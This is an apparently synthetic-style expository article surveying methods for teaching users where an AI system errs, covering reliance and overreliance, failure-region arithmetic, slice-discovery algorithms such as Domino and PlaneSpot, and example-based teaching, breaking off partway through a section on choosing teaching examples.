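# Teaching users where an AI errs: selected examples, learned rules and behavior descriptions

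## What a user needs to know about an AI's errors

People who work with an AI system have to keep deciding whether to use its answer or their own. A doctor faces this choice when a program flags a patient as high-risk, as does a student when a chatbot solves an equation. Teaching users where an AI errs is a family of methods for improving these decisions. Researchers look for the kinds of cases the system often gets wrong and describe them to users, so that users can be careful in those cases and rely on the system in others. The methods come from human-computer interaction and machine learning. They apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, and to general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots.

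Often all a user knows about a system's reliability is its average accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask what a score of 85% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, could mean to an everyday user. Even a user who understands the score faces one case at a time, and an average over all cases doesn't show which ones the AI gets wrong. If she knows only that the AI is right more often than she is, she should always follow it, and then she does exactly as well as the AI would without her. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make this point and add that a person can do better by considering the features of the case. Their example is a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but can go wrong in snowy landscapes, so experienced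 photographers often override it when they see snow.

### Reliance and mental models

Reliance is the behavior of acting on an AI's output, either by accepting its answer or by letting it answer in the first place. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that factors other than trust affect reliance, so a person who wants to save time may rely on a system she doesn't much trust. Overreliance is relying on the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is not relying on it when it is right and one's own answer is wrong.

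Researchers count overreliance and underreliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main schemes, each used in ten. One counts every rejection of correct advice as underreliance and every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. The other includes only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both, because in other cases the person may agree with the AI by coincidence. Rates of overreliance from different experiments are therefore not always comparable.

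A user's mental model is her set of beliefs about when the AI succeeds and when it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) represents it in its simplest form as a function that assigns "trust" or "don't trust" to each case, based on the features the person can see. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient program, using advice from a classifier that predicts readmission to hospital. Suppose the classifier always errs on young patients with low blood pressure and never on anyone else. A doctor who has noticed this can override it for those patients. A doctor who believes it errs on all young patients will reject good advice, and one who has noticed nothing will accept bad advice. The doctor and the classifier may also see different features. For example, the doctor may know that a patient skips his medication when this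 isn't in the health record.

In this example, young patients with low blood pressure are a failure region, a describable group of cases on which the AI errs clearly more often than it does overall. The group has to be describable because nobody can teach a user to avoid mistakes that have nothing in common. Real failure regions usually also contain plenty of cases that the AI gets right. Bansal and colleagues' clean example is an easy one to learn, since they found that people learn simple, predictable error patterns more readily than complicated or erratic ones.

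### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI have 100 cases to decide. The AI is 90% accurate on 80 of them and 40% accurate on the other 20, which form a failure region. The person is 70% accurate on both groups. The table shows the expected number of right answers under four ways of dividing the work.

| Policy | The 80 ordinary cases | The 20 in the failure region | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
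| Always follow the AI | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Always decide alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Follow the AI except in the failure region | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Follow the AI only in the failure region | 56 | 8 | 64 |

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's help. In the third row it is 86%, above both the AI's 80% and the person's 70%, a result researchers call complementarity. The gain comes only from the person learning when not to follow the AI, since neither has improved at the task. In the last row, the user has a reversed mental model, trusting the AI where it tends to be wrong and overriding it where it tends to be right, and she does worse than she would have without the AI.

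Complementarity is a high standard. A team that scored 75% here would still do better than the person alone, and that may be good enough in a job where a human has to make the final decision.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give the general form of this arithmetic. They divide cases into "regimes", within each of which the error rates are fixed. Let regime *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of all cases, and let the AI, the person and the team err there at rates *aᵢ*, *hᵢ* and *cᵢ*. Complementarity then means that

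Σ *pᵢcᵢ* < min(Σ *pᵢaᵢ*, Σ *pᵢhᵢ*).

In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, and the right side is the smaller of 0.20 and 0.30. Donahue and colleagues assume that within any one regime the team's error rate lies between those of its two members. They prove that complementarity is then impossible in two situations: when neither party's error rate varies between regimes, and when one party is at least as good as the other in every regime. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) restates both results. The second situation would arise in the example if the person were only 35% accurate in the failure region. She would get 7 of the 20 cases there right and the AI would get 8, so even a true warning about the region would leave the team with one fewer right answer.

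A user can also apply a warning too widely. Each case in the failure region that the person takes over adds 0.3 right answers on average (0.7 minus 0.4), while each ordinary case she takes over by mistake loses 0.2 (0.9 minus 0.7). If she recognizes a share *h* of the failure region and wrongly includes a share *f* of the ordinary cases, the expected number of right answers is 80 + 6*h* − 16*f*. Even if she recognizes every case in the region, wrongly including 30 of the 80 ordinary cases cancels the whole gain. So the description has to be both true and precise enough for a user to apply.

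It is also possible to score higher than 86. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) traces complementarity to corrections, in which one party identifies and repairs the other's errors case by case. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent within each group, a person who decides alone in the failure region repairs about 8.4 of the AI's 12 errors there and spoils about 2.4 of its 8 right answers, for the same net gain of 6. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would reach about 94. Ferrario uses this figure as the benchmark for complementarity and proves that a team which only ever picks one of its members' answers cannot beat it. The more common benchmark is the better of the two averages, here 80. Knowing the failure regions gets a user past 80, but the regions themselves limit how close she can get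 to 94.

Some overreliance therefore survives even perfect teaching. The user in the third row of the table accepts 8 wrong answers among the ordinary cases, and each counts as overreliance under the definition above. Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcome like this. They imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same behavior counts as appropriate once and inappropriate once. They would rather ask whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what she could have known. That seems the fairer test of a user, and it measures what teaching can change, although outcomes are much easier to count.

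### Confidence scores and explanations

Many systems already attach information about reliability to their answers. A confidence score estimates how likely one answer is to be right. An explanation is meant to make one answer intelligible, for instance by highlighting the words in a review that led a classifier to label it fake. A failure region is a whole kind of case in which the AI tends to err, so a user who has learned one can recognize it before the AI has answered, or decide not to ask. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) distinguishes explaining why a system produced an output from describing the pattern its outputs tend to follow. A designer can show all three kinds of information together.

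Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can fail to show users where the AI errs, so it can't replace the other information they need. Calibration, the usual test of a score, means that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Suppose the AI in the example reports 80% confidence on all 100 cases. It is perfectly calibrated, because it gets exactly 80 of them right, but its score is the same inside the failure region as outside it. Suppose the person is just as well calibrated and reports 70% every time. Then no rule based on the two confidence levels can separate the 80 ordinary cases from the other 20.

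That is an extreme case, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that the difficulty is general. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one decision, such as by averaging them or siding with whoever is more confident. Every such rule, unless it essentially always sides with the same party, does worse in some settings than the *less* accurate of the two. This is because calibration holds over all of a party's predictions, but not necessarily over a subset of them. Among cases where the AI is 95% confident and the person disagrees, the AI may be right far less than 95% of the time. The one exception is that it is safe to defer to a calibrated party that is completely certain.

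Confidence scores can still be useful, because the theorem concerns only what a rule can guarantee in every possible setting, and a given rule may do well in a particular one. But the theorem shows what is missing, which is knowledge of whether the human or the AI does better on which cases. Peng and colleagues conclude that someone has to learn this from data on how both perform, and they point to systems trained to hand some cases over to a human. Teaching the user is another way to use this kind of knowledge.

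### The four steps

The techniques differ considerably in detail but follow the same four steps. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) describe these steps for language models in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

1. **Collect cases.** Researchers choose a system and a set of cases with known correct answers, run the system on them, and sort the cases into those it got right and those it got wrong. A weakness that no case in the set exposes will stay hidden through all the later steps.
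2. **Find and describe the failure regions.** A person or a program looks for groups in which errors pile up and puts into words what the cases in each group have in common. Such a description is a failure pattern; "linear equations in one variable" is one of Stringham and colleagues' examples. If the errors are scattered over many small types, there will be too many patterns to remember, and each will apply too rarely to be of much use.
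3. **Teach them.** The pattern becomes guidance, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable. Designers have tried three main formats: selected examples of the AI's behavior, automatically learned rules, and written statements of its accuracy on a specific kind of case.
4. **Measure the effect.** An experiment compares people's decisions with and without the teaching. The obvious measure is team accuracy. Another is failure anticipation, which is how well a user predicts, case by case, whether the AI will be right or wrong.

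In the 100-case example, step 2 would go well because the failure region contains 12 of the AI's 20 errors but only a fifth of the cases. If step 2 produces a vague or mistaken pattern, the teaching will fail no matter how good the lesson is. A poor result in step 4 is not enough to identify which step went wrong.

### Why developers do not simply fix the failure

A developer who has reached step 2 knows what is wrong with the system. Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons to burden the user with that knowledge too.

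A neural network's behavior comes from training, so developers can't fix an error by correcting a faulty line of code, and a change that removes one failure can create another. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed practitioners who had tried to fix one problem and then seen the model start to fail in an unrelated way. Aspen Hopkins and Serena Booth found practitioners who avoided or limited updates because they worried about breaking their models. Some weaknesses also persist after developers discover them. When Cabrera and colleagues were writing in 2023, language models still failed basic tests of logic, a weakness developers had known about for years.

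Repairing a system may also require many new training examples, which take time and money to collect, and the most helpful ones can be the hardest to get. Cabrera and colleagues mention images from across the world and recordings of diverse accents. People will go on using the flawed system until it is repaired, and a description of the flaw lets them work around it. Cabrera and colleagues present these descriptions as an interim measure, not a substitute for repair.

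Their last reason concerns users who have already adapted to the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) also describes how people build up expectations of a system over many interactions, which an update can then break. Suppose an update to the AI in the 100-case example raises its accuracy on the 20 difficult cases to 90% but lowers it to 40% on 20 others, leaving its average at 80%. A user who still answers the original 20 herself gets 14 right, where the AI would get 18. She accepts the AI's answers on the other 80, getting 8 right in the new failure region and 54 right among the remaining 60. Her total falls from 86 to 76, below the 80 she would get by accepting every answer. Users therefore need to be taught again after a fix, and somebody has to search for the failure regions again each time the system changes.

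## Finding the regions where a model fails

Finding failure regions is easy when somebody has already labeled the cases. A hospital that records every patient's age and blood pressure can calculate a classifier's error rate for each combination of the two and see where it is highest. Photographs and free text rarely come with such labels, and a developer who adds them has to guess in advance which will matter. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) lists age group, pose, background and lighting among the factors that might cause a vision model to make errors. Slice discovery automatically searches for coherent groups of data on which a model has a high error rate, and many of its methods need no labels for the groups. A group is coherent if people can describe it with a single idea, such as "zebras" or "reviews in Spanish".

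The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Embed the cases. A neural network turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. Researchers use cases that the model didn't train on. As Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, point out, a network often gets nearly all of its training data right, so its few errors there reveal little.
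2. Cluster the cases, taking the errors into account. Ordinary clustering would put photographs of zebras together whether or not the model recognized them. Slice-discovery algorithms also use the model's predictions or its loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction was, so that the zebras it misses can form a cluster of their own.
3. Rank the clusters, so that people look at the worst ones first.
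4. Name what the cases in a cluster have in common. Either a person looks at them and writes a description, or a program proposes a phrase.

### Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, skips the sorting of all the data into clusters. It searches for a single ball-shaped area of the embedding space in which the average loss is as high as possible. The embedding is the final hidden layer of the model under study, the last set of numbers it computes before its answer. For a ball with center μ and precision τ (a larger τ means a smaller ball), a case with embedding *xᵢ* gets the weight

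*kᵢ* = max(1 − τ‖*xᵢ* − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the center and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, Σ*kᵢℓᵢ* / Σ*kᵢ*, on condition that the weights add up to some minimum size. Without that condition, the best ball would tend to shrink around a few terrible predictions. d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum at 2% of the data for images and 5% for everything else. To find another region, they reduce the losses of the cases already covered and search again.

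In a model that guessed gender from photographs of faces, the spotlights covered side views, young children and shadowed faces, among others. In a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, one spotlight covered reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently labeled negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabeled, such as complaints with four or five stars. A developer who only sorted the reviews by loss would have found the labeling mistakes but missed the problem with Spanish.

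Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, sorts all the data into clusters and also names them. For photographs, its embeddings come from CLIP, a separate model that learned from 400 million images with accompanying text to place an image and a fitting description close together. Domino then fits a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud *j* has its own location, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions. The algorithm adjusts the clouds to maximize

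Σ*ᵢ* log Σ*ⱼ* P(*j*) · P(*zᵢ* | *j*) · P(*yᵢ* | *j*)^γ · P(*ŷᵢ* | *j*)^γ,

where *zᵢ* is the embedding of case *i*, *yᵢ* its true label and *ŷᵢ* the model's prediction.

A model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays may learn to rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment. The collapsed lungs without a drain look alike and have the same true label and wrong prediction, so all three factors pull them into one cloud. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. If γ is very low, the clouds just group similar pictures, while a very high γ produces clouds of identical mistakes, whatever the pictures look like.

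Domino fits 25 clouds and ranks them by the gap between the model's predictions and the labels in each cloud, summing |*p̂* − *p*| over the classes. If 90% of the patients in a cloud have a collapsed lung and the model predicts one for 30%, each of the two classes contributes 0.6 and the score is 1.2. To name a cloud, Domino averages the cloud's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the difference. The subtraction helps the name describe what distinguishes these cases rather than their class.

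PlaneSpot, introduced by Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, goes back to using the model's own final layer. Working on one class at a time, it compresses the embedding to two numbers and adds a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. It fits a Gaussian mixture to these triples, choosing the number of clusters with a standard criterion that penalizes extra ones. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors and leaves people to name them. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that attaching the loss to a long embedding often fails, probably because the many other numbers outweigh it. PlaneSpot attaches the confidence score to only two other numbers.

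### How well the methods find known failures

To score a method, researchers need to know where a model fails, so they usually plant the failures themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which a model did badly on a rare subgroup, relied on a misleading correlation or had learned from wrong labels. Domino found the planted group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On natural images, Domino ranked the group's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of failure. For misleading correlations, though, dividing the data by true label and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model.

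Plumb and colleagues tested the methods on artificial images of colored shapes, where they knew every failure region, and then on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Yu and colleagues later ran the same three methods on the benchmark from the Domino project. The last column of the table shows precision at 10, the share of a cluster's top ten cases that belong to the planted group, averaged over the three kinds of failure.

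| Method | Regions found, colored shapes | Regions found, COCO | Precision at 10, Domino's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 35% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 47% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 25% |

PlaneSpot came first in its own designers' tests and last in the other comparison. Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, beat all three with 56%. It links each case to its nearest neighbors and selects cases with a high loss and many links to one another. Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD each won the comparison that their own designers ran, so the rankings are a weak guide to which will work best on a new model.

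The difficulties Plumb and colleagues found probably apply more widely. Every method did worse when a model had more failure regions, and nearly all did worse when the regions were narrower. Many of the misses happened because a method merged two regions into one cluster. On real photographs, no method found half of the planted regions, although the standard for counting a region as found was looser than with the shapes. Any list of failure regions given to a user is therefore likely to be incomplete.

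### Which regions are worth teaching

Users can remember only a few warnings, so someone has to choose among the regions a search finds. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures, both of which apply to all the cases that fit a description, including those the AI gets right.

Coverage = errors in the region ÷ all errors

Error ratio = wrong answers in the region ÷ right answers in the region

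Coverage measures what share of the AI's errors a warning would address. The error ratio measures how well the description separates errors from successes. At an error ratio of *r*, the AI's error rate on the cases that match the description is *r*/(1 + *r*), so a ratio of 1.0 means it is wrong half the time and 0.33 means it is wrong about one time in four. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors on 1,000 cases, and a search finds two regions.

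| | All cases | Small region | Large region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Errors | 200 | 30 | 150 |
| Coverage | 100% | 15% | 75% |
| Error ratio | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Right answers from the AI | 800 | 30 | 450 |
| Right answers from a person who is 70% accurate | 700 | 42 | 420 |

Improving one measure tends to worsen the other, because a broader description covers more errors but usually more right answers too. If the person takes over the small region, she gains 12 right answers, but 170 of the AI's 200 errors are outside it. The large region contains most of the errors, but the AI errs there only a little more often than overall (25% against 20%). If she took over all 600 cases there, she would lose 30 right answers. In general, taking over a region helps only if the person's accuracy there is above 1/(1 + *r*), which is 50% for the small region and 75% for the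 large one.

Neither measure includes the person's own accuracy, whereas the IntegrAI algorithm searches for regions where the human and the AI perform differently. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5 in their analysis, meaning the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They add that a ratio of 0.33 may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis, and they recommend setting the threshold together with the people affected. A warning can also ask users to double-check the AI's answer, which may take them longer but needn't lead to fewer right answers. A large region with a low error ratio may contain a narrower one worth looking for.

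Domino and PlaneSpot would rank these two regions in opposite orders. PlaneSpot's score, error rate times number of errors, is 15 for the small region and 37.5 for the large one. Domino's score depends only on proportions. If all the errors go in the same direction, it is 1.0 for the small region and 0.5 for the large one. A team that teaches from the top of either list is choosing between coverage and error ratio, perhaps without noticing.

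### Do people describe the clusters correctly?

A person's description of a cluster can be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people get it right. They trained an image model on COCO and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). They took each algorithm's top four clusters for each object, 40 in all, and added 20 sets of randomly picked errors for comparison.

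The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each looked at 12 sets without knowing which method had produced them. A set contained up to 20 images, with the model's errors marked in red. For each set, participants wrote a hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza", marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the set was to describe. The study collected 180 hypotheses, three for each set.

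Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on a new sample of images. Let *D* be all the images of an object and Φ those that fit the hypothesis. The performance gap of the model *f* is

Gap(*f*, Φ) = accuracy of *f* on *D* − accuracy of *f* on Φ,

and a hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was larger than 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Finding every fitting image by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had CLIP rank the images by similarity to the hypothesis, inspected the top ones and kept up to 40 that really fitted. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 such images. That left 136.

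Of the hypotheses based on Domino's clusters, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, but the order of the three stayed the same at every threshold the researchers tried. Participants also found both algorithms' clusters easier to describe than random errors. Still, about a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's clusters would have been false warnings if taught to users without checking.

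The researchers also found that people can't reliably tell a good cluster from a misleading one by how well a description fits it. On average, participants marked 12.9 of the 20 images as fitting their hypothesis for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, although Domino led to far more correct hypotheses. Across the two algorithms, the number of fitting images had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06) or with the size of the performance gap (0.08). Even when at least 15 images fitted, only 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on the algorithms' clusters. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, but the results don't support earlier researchers' practice of treating a good fit as a sign that the method worked.

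People also interpret the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 clusters, and for 30% they gave three different ones. A team that has only one person describe each cluster may therefore get a description that others would not give. Johnson and colleagues suggest using the disagreement by having people discuss the candidate descriptions.

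The percentages are approximate, because the sample that CLIP retrieves may not represent the whole group. For example, the model recognized 88% of the broccoli photographs that CLIP ranked highest but only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. For that reason, Johnson and colleagues also used CLIP to choose the images that stood in for *D*. The participants were students looking at everyday objects, and radiologists looking at X-rays might describe clusters better.

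### Why a coherent cluster can mislead

This happens because the second step of the procedure uses the model's errors to form the clusters. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. If there are 200 such photographs, the model gets 20 wrong, and an algorithm that looks for errors may return just those 20. Since the model fails on every image in this cluster, anyone who looks at it will conclude that the model can't recognize zebras when people are present. But if the model's accuracy on zebras overall is 85%, the performance gap for this description is −5 points. A user who learned this "failure pattern" would start overriding the model on photographs where it does better than usual.

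The description fits the cluster perfectly, but the cluster left out the 180 other photographs that fit the same description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) also distinguishes between the group that an algorithm returns and the complete group that fits its description. It presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to collect all the cases matching a description so that developers can test it. The distinction also affects coverage and error ratio. In the zebra example, the cluster alone has 20 wrong answers and no right ones, so its error ratio is infinite, while the complete group has a ratio of 20/180, or 0.11. Someone who computed the two measures on the cluster alone would therefore recommend a harmful lesson.

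### Describing first and testing afterwards

Several newer methods start with descriptions and then measure the error rate on the cases that fit them. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call this "tag-then-slice", in contrast to the older "slice-then-tag". They were responding to clusters that people couldn't interpret and to automatic names such as "a photo of setup by banana". A model that handles both images and text proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, such as lighting, and then tags every image with them. The program goes through combinations of tags, skips those that fewer than ten images share, and drops any combination on which the model being tested does better than on the broader group it came from. Since a group contains every image with the right tags, including those the tested model gets right, the zebra problem mostly disappears if the tags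 are accurate.

Tags are less useful when the failure depends on how things relate, such as one object partly hiding another. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to write the hypotheses. It collects sentences from captions or radiology reports that describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. From these, the language model might infer that a classifier needs a chest tube in the image to detect a collapsed lung, and the researchers then measure the error rate on images without one. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to individual objects in an image. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, and the hypothesis is kept only if the error rate rises with the score. On the researchers' own benchmark of detection errors, precision at 10 rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

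Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that a description from a separate language model may be unrelated to why the original model failed. Their method applies only to models that first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin", and then derive the answer from them. It groups errors in which the model got the same concepts wrong. Knowing the cause helps a developer repair the model, but it matters less for teaching, since a user mainly has to recognize the risky cases. CB-SLICE also forms its groups from errors alone, so somebody would still have to check each description on cases the model gets right.

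In open-ended text, it is often unclear which answers count as errors. *BehaviorBox* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing two language models and searching for kinds of text on which one does better than the other. *ProbeLLM* (2026) replaces the fixed test set with an adaptive search for failures, and it found a broader range of them than static benchmarks did. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an algorithm to choose a limited number of cases, and people label the group each one belongs to. The researchers tested this method on the classification of toxic comments.

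### Patterns that arise by chance

Among many tested descriptions, some will likely show high error rates by luck. HiBug2 identified about 500 error slices in CLIP alone. If a model's true error rate were 20% on each of 500 groups of ten images, about 60 groups would still show an error rate of 40% or more. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) address this in *Measurement Under Selection* with JANUS, a procedure that checks proposed patterns before anyone reports them.

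1. Write down the candidate descriptions before looking at the errors, and split the cases into a discovery half and a holdout half.
2. In the discovery half, compute for each description the difference between the error rates of the cases that fit and those that don't.
3. Shuffle which cases carry each description, and compute the differences again. These decoys show how large a difference luck can produce.
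4. Keep the descriptions whose differences are large enough that, judging by the decoys, at most about 10% of those kept would be flukes.
5. Report a description only if, in the holdout half, the difference has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, with 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains, so a user would have needed only one lesson. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no patterns.

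The model may still have failure regions there. In simulations with samples of about these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and its confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was 36 points or more. An audit this small would probably not confirm the large region in the earlier example, which had an error rate of 25% inside and 12.5% outside.

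The decoys were no better than standard statistical tests, and with many candidates they let through more false patterns. With 41 candidates and no real pattern, JANUS selected at least one in 23% of runs. The holdout check, which keeps some cases aside, cut that to 8.5%, while a standard correction for multiple tests combined with the same check reached 1.4%. The holdout check is therefore the part most worth copying, and a team can use it with any of the methods above.

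## Teaching with selected examples

Once a team knows where an AI fails, the team can show users some of those failures. A teaching example is a case chosen to show how the AI behaves on similar cases. Users infer the failure pattern from the examples, so nobody has to describe it. However, they may infer a different pattern from the one the designer intended.

### Learning from feedback

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers practice predicting the errors of an AI that answers questions about photographs. The researchers picked seven questions by hand, including "What color is the umbrella?" and "How many people are there?". Each worker saw one question paired with 100 photographs. For the first 50, the worker predicted whether the AI would answer correctly and then learned whether it had. The worker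 was then tested on the last 50 without feedback.

Workers who never got feedback were right 62.7% of the time, not much better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting that the AI would succeed. Feedback raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, to about 76%. Other workers had to predict the AI's exact answer out of 1,000 possible ones, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Always naming the AI's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so the workers who got feedback had learned more than its most common answers. Some commented that the AI named the brightest color in the picture or couldn't count large groups.

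The researchers also showed some workers explanations, such as the AI's confidence in its top answers or a map of the image areas that influenced it most. The explanations made no significant difference.

People can therefore learn to anticipate an AI's failures from examples, even when nobody has carefully selected them. But these workers needed 50 photographs to learn about a single question. Few users would study that many for every kind of case, so researchers look for a few examples that teach a lot. The study also measured only predictions, and a person who can predict an AI's errors may still not make better decisions with its help.

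*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether selecting the examples helps. Workers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple classifier got 86% right. The tutorial consisted of ten reviews, with colored highlights on the words that mattered most to the classifier. For one group, an algorithm called SP-LIME chose reviews that together covered as many of the important words as possible. For another, the algorithm also made sure that important words came up again after a gap, since spaced repetition helps students remember. A third group saw ten random reviews. The other three groups got a list of written guidelines, the guidelines plus selected reviews, or no training. Each of the six groups had 80 workers, and all of them then judged 20 new reviews without help from the classifier.

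Accuracy after training was about 60% with every tutorial. Only the guidelines and the random reviews improved accuracy significantly over no training, and the selected reviews did no better than the random ones. In a smaller study in which participants thought aloud, many just memorized words. One remembered that "Chicago" was a sign of deception but couldn't "find a rhyme or reason" for the highlights. (People who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.) Of the workers who got both guidelines and selected reviews, 90% called the training helpful, although their accuracy wasn't significantly higher than that of the untrained group.

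In a later experiment, workers also saw highlights while they judged the new reviews. Training did raise accuracy in this experiment, with all three kinds of highlighting that Lai and colleagues tried.

These tutorials taught people how to spot fake reviews. They couldn't have taught anyone when to overrule the classifier, because all ten reviews came from its own training data and it had labeled them all correctly. So the study is only indirect evidence about teaching people where an AI errs. It does suggest that the examples that best represent a model aren't necessarily the ones people learn most from.

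### A model of the learner

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) look for the examples that would most improve the learner's decisions. This requires a mathematical model of how people generalize from an example to new cases.

In their model, a person faces a case *z* and either answers it herself or lets the AI answer. Before any teaching she has a habit, *g₀*, such as letting the AI answer whenever she feels unsure. From each teaching example *i* she remembers the case *zᵢ* and a lesson *rᵢ*, which is 1 for "let the AI answer" and 0 for "answer it yourself". She also forms an idea of how far the lesson extends, represented by a threshold *γᵢ*. She recalls the example only if its similarity to the new case, *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*), is above the threshold, so a high threshold limits the lesson to a small region around the example.

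Let *B*(*z*) be the set of examples that come to mind. If it is empty, she falls back on her habit. Otherwise the examples vote, and each vote counts in proportion to similarity. The share of the vote for decision *k* is

Σ *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) over the examples in *B*(*z*) with *rᵢ* = *k*, divided by Σ *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) over all the examples in *B*(*z*),

and she makes whichever decision has the larger share.

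Suppose a person has studied four examples and now gets a question about an actor who used to play professional football.

| Remembered example | Lesson | Threshold | Similarity to the new question | Does it come to mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A footballer | Let the AI answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| An actor | Answer it yourself | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A stadium | Let the AI answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
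| A river | Answer it yourself | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |

The votes for the AI add up to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and the only vote against is 0.8. The AI's share is 1.3/2.1, or 62%, so she lets it answer, even though the most similar example taught her the opposite. If she had applied the lesson about the stadium a little more narrowly, with a threshold of 0.65, it wouldn't have come to mind, and she would have answered the question herself, by 0.8 to 0.7. Two people who study the same examples can make different decisions depending on how broadly they apply each lesson.

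The idea comes from cognitive science research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. Mozannar and colleagues add the prior habit, which standard nearest-neighbor models leave out. They also assume that the person's skill at the task stays the same, as it might for an expert who is new to the AI.

To use the model, a designer has to know how often the person errs on different cases, when she habitually defers and which cases she finds similar. Mozannar and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from earlier data. The designer could test for the habit or assume that people defer when they are likely to be wrong. They use embeddings to measure similarity. This seems the weakest of the three estimates, because two questions with similar embeddings may not remind a person of each other.

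### Choosing the examples

The algorithm needs a set of cases that have known answers and that the AI didn't train on. For each case, it works out whether the AI or the person should answer, choosing the AI if its expected loss is no higher than the person's. It then adds examples to the lesson one at a time.

1. Start with no examples, so that the simulated person follows her habit everywhere.
2. Try out every case as the next example, with every threshold that would draw the edge of its region at another case in the data. For each combination, simulate the person's decisions on the whole dataset and add up the losses.
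3. Keep the example and threshold that reduce the total loss the most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lesson has the planned number of examples.

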